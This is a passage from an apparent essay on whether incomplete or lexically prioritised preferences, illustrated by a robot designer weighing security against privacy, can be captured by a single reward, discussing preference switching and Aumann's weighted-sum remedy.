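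Whether the limit violates independence depends on what it applies to. An animal dies when its actual temperature leaves the safe range, not when its expected temperature does. A limit on each actual history satisfies independence, as it did for Chipman's investor. Only a limit on the probability of death violates it, and it isn't clear that animals have one. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that dopamine neurons carry many signals instead of one, and that artificial agents with several competing parts can outperform agents with a single reward. These findings concern how a brain or program learns, and a learner may well use many signals to pursue a goal that one number could express.

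### Must a goal be ranked before anyone can act on it?

Having to act doesn't by itself show that preferences are complete. The usual argument that it does is that a robot must either keep a log or not, so whatever it does reveals a ranking. But keeping a log on Monday shows only that the designer didn't think it worse than not keeping one, and the robot could do the opposite on Tuesday without contradicting her.

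However, a robot that treats missing preferences as permission to switch can end up with an option she thinks is worse. If it starts with N⁺, it may switch to L, since she does not prefer N⁺ to L, and then to N, since she does not prefer L to N. Yet she prefers N⁺ to N. The robot can prevent this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them, but that requires memory beyond the physical state.

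Aumann's theorem offers a remedy that requires no memory. The designer adds her utilities with positive weights, and the robot maximizes the sum. With equal weights, L and N both score 12 and N⁺ scores 14. If security counts double, L scores 22, N⁺ 18 and N 15. N⁺ scores higher than N under both weightings, and the designer never ranks another available plan above the one that maximizes the sum. This remedy fails for an absolute priority, because every finite weight on safety reverses some of the designer's strict preferences.

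Incomplete goals have rewards if a reward only has to produce a policy the designer doesn't object to. They don't if it has to reproduce her ranking exactly, because adding the utilities settles the choice between security and privacy, which she left open. This matters in practice when she would rather have the robot ask her. The two separate utilities show which choices she has left open, so the robot could stop and ask whenever they disagree. Adding them together loses that information, and a robot with equal weights will drop the log for one extra parcel.
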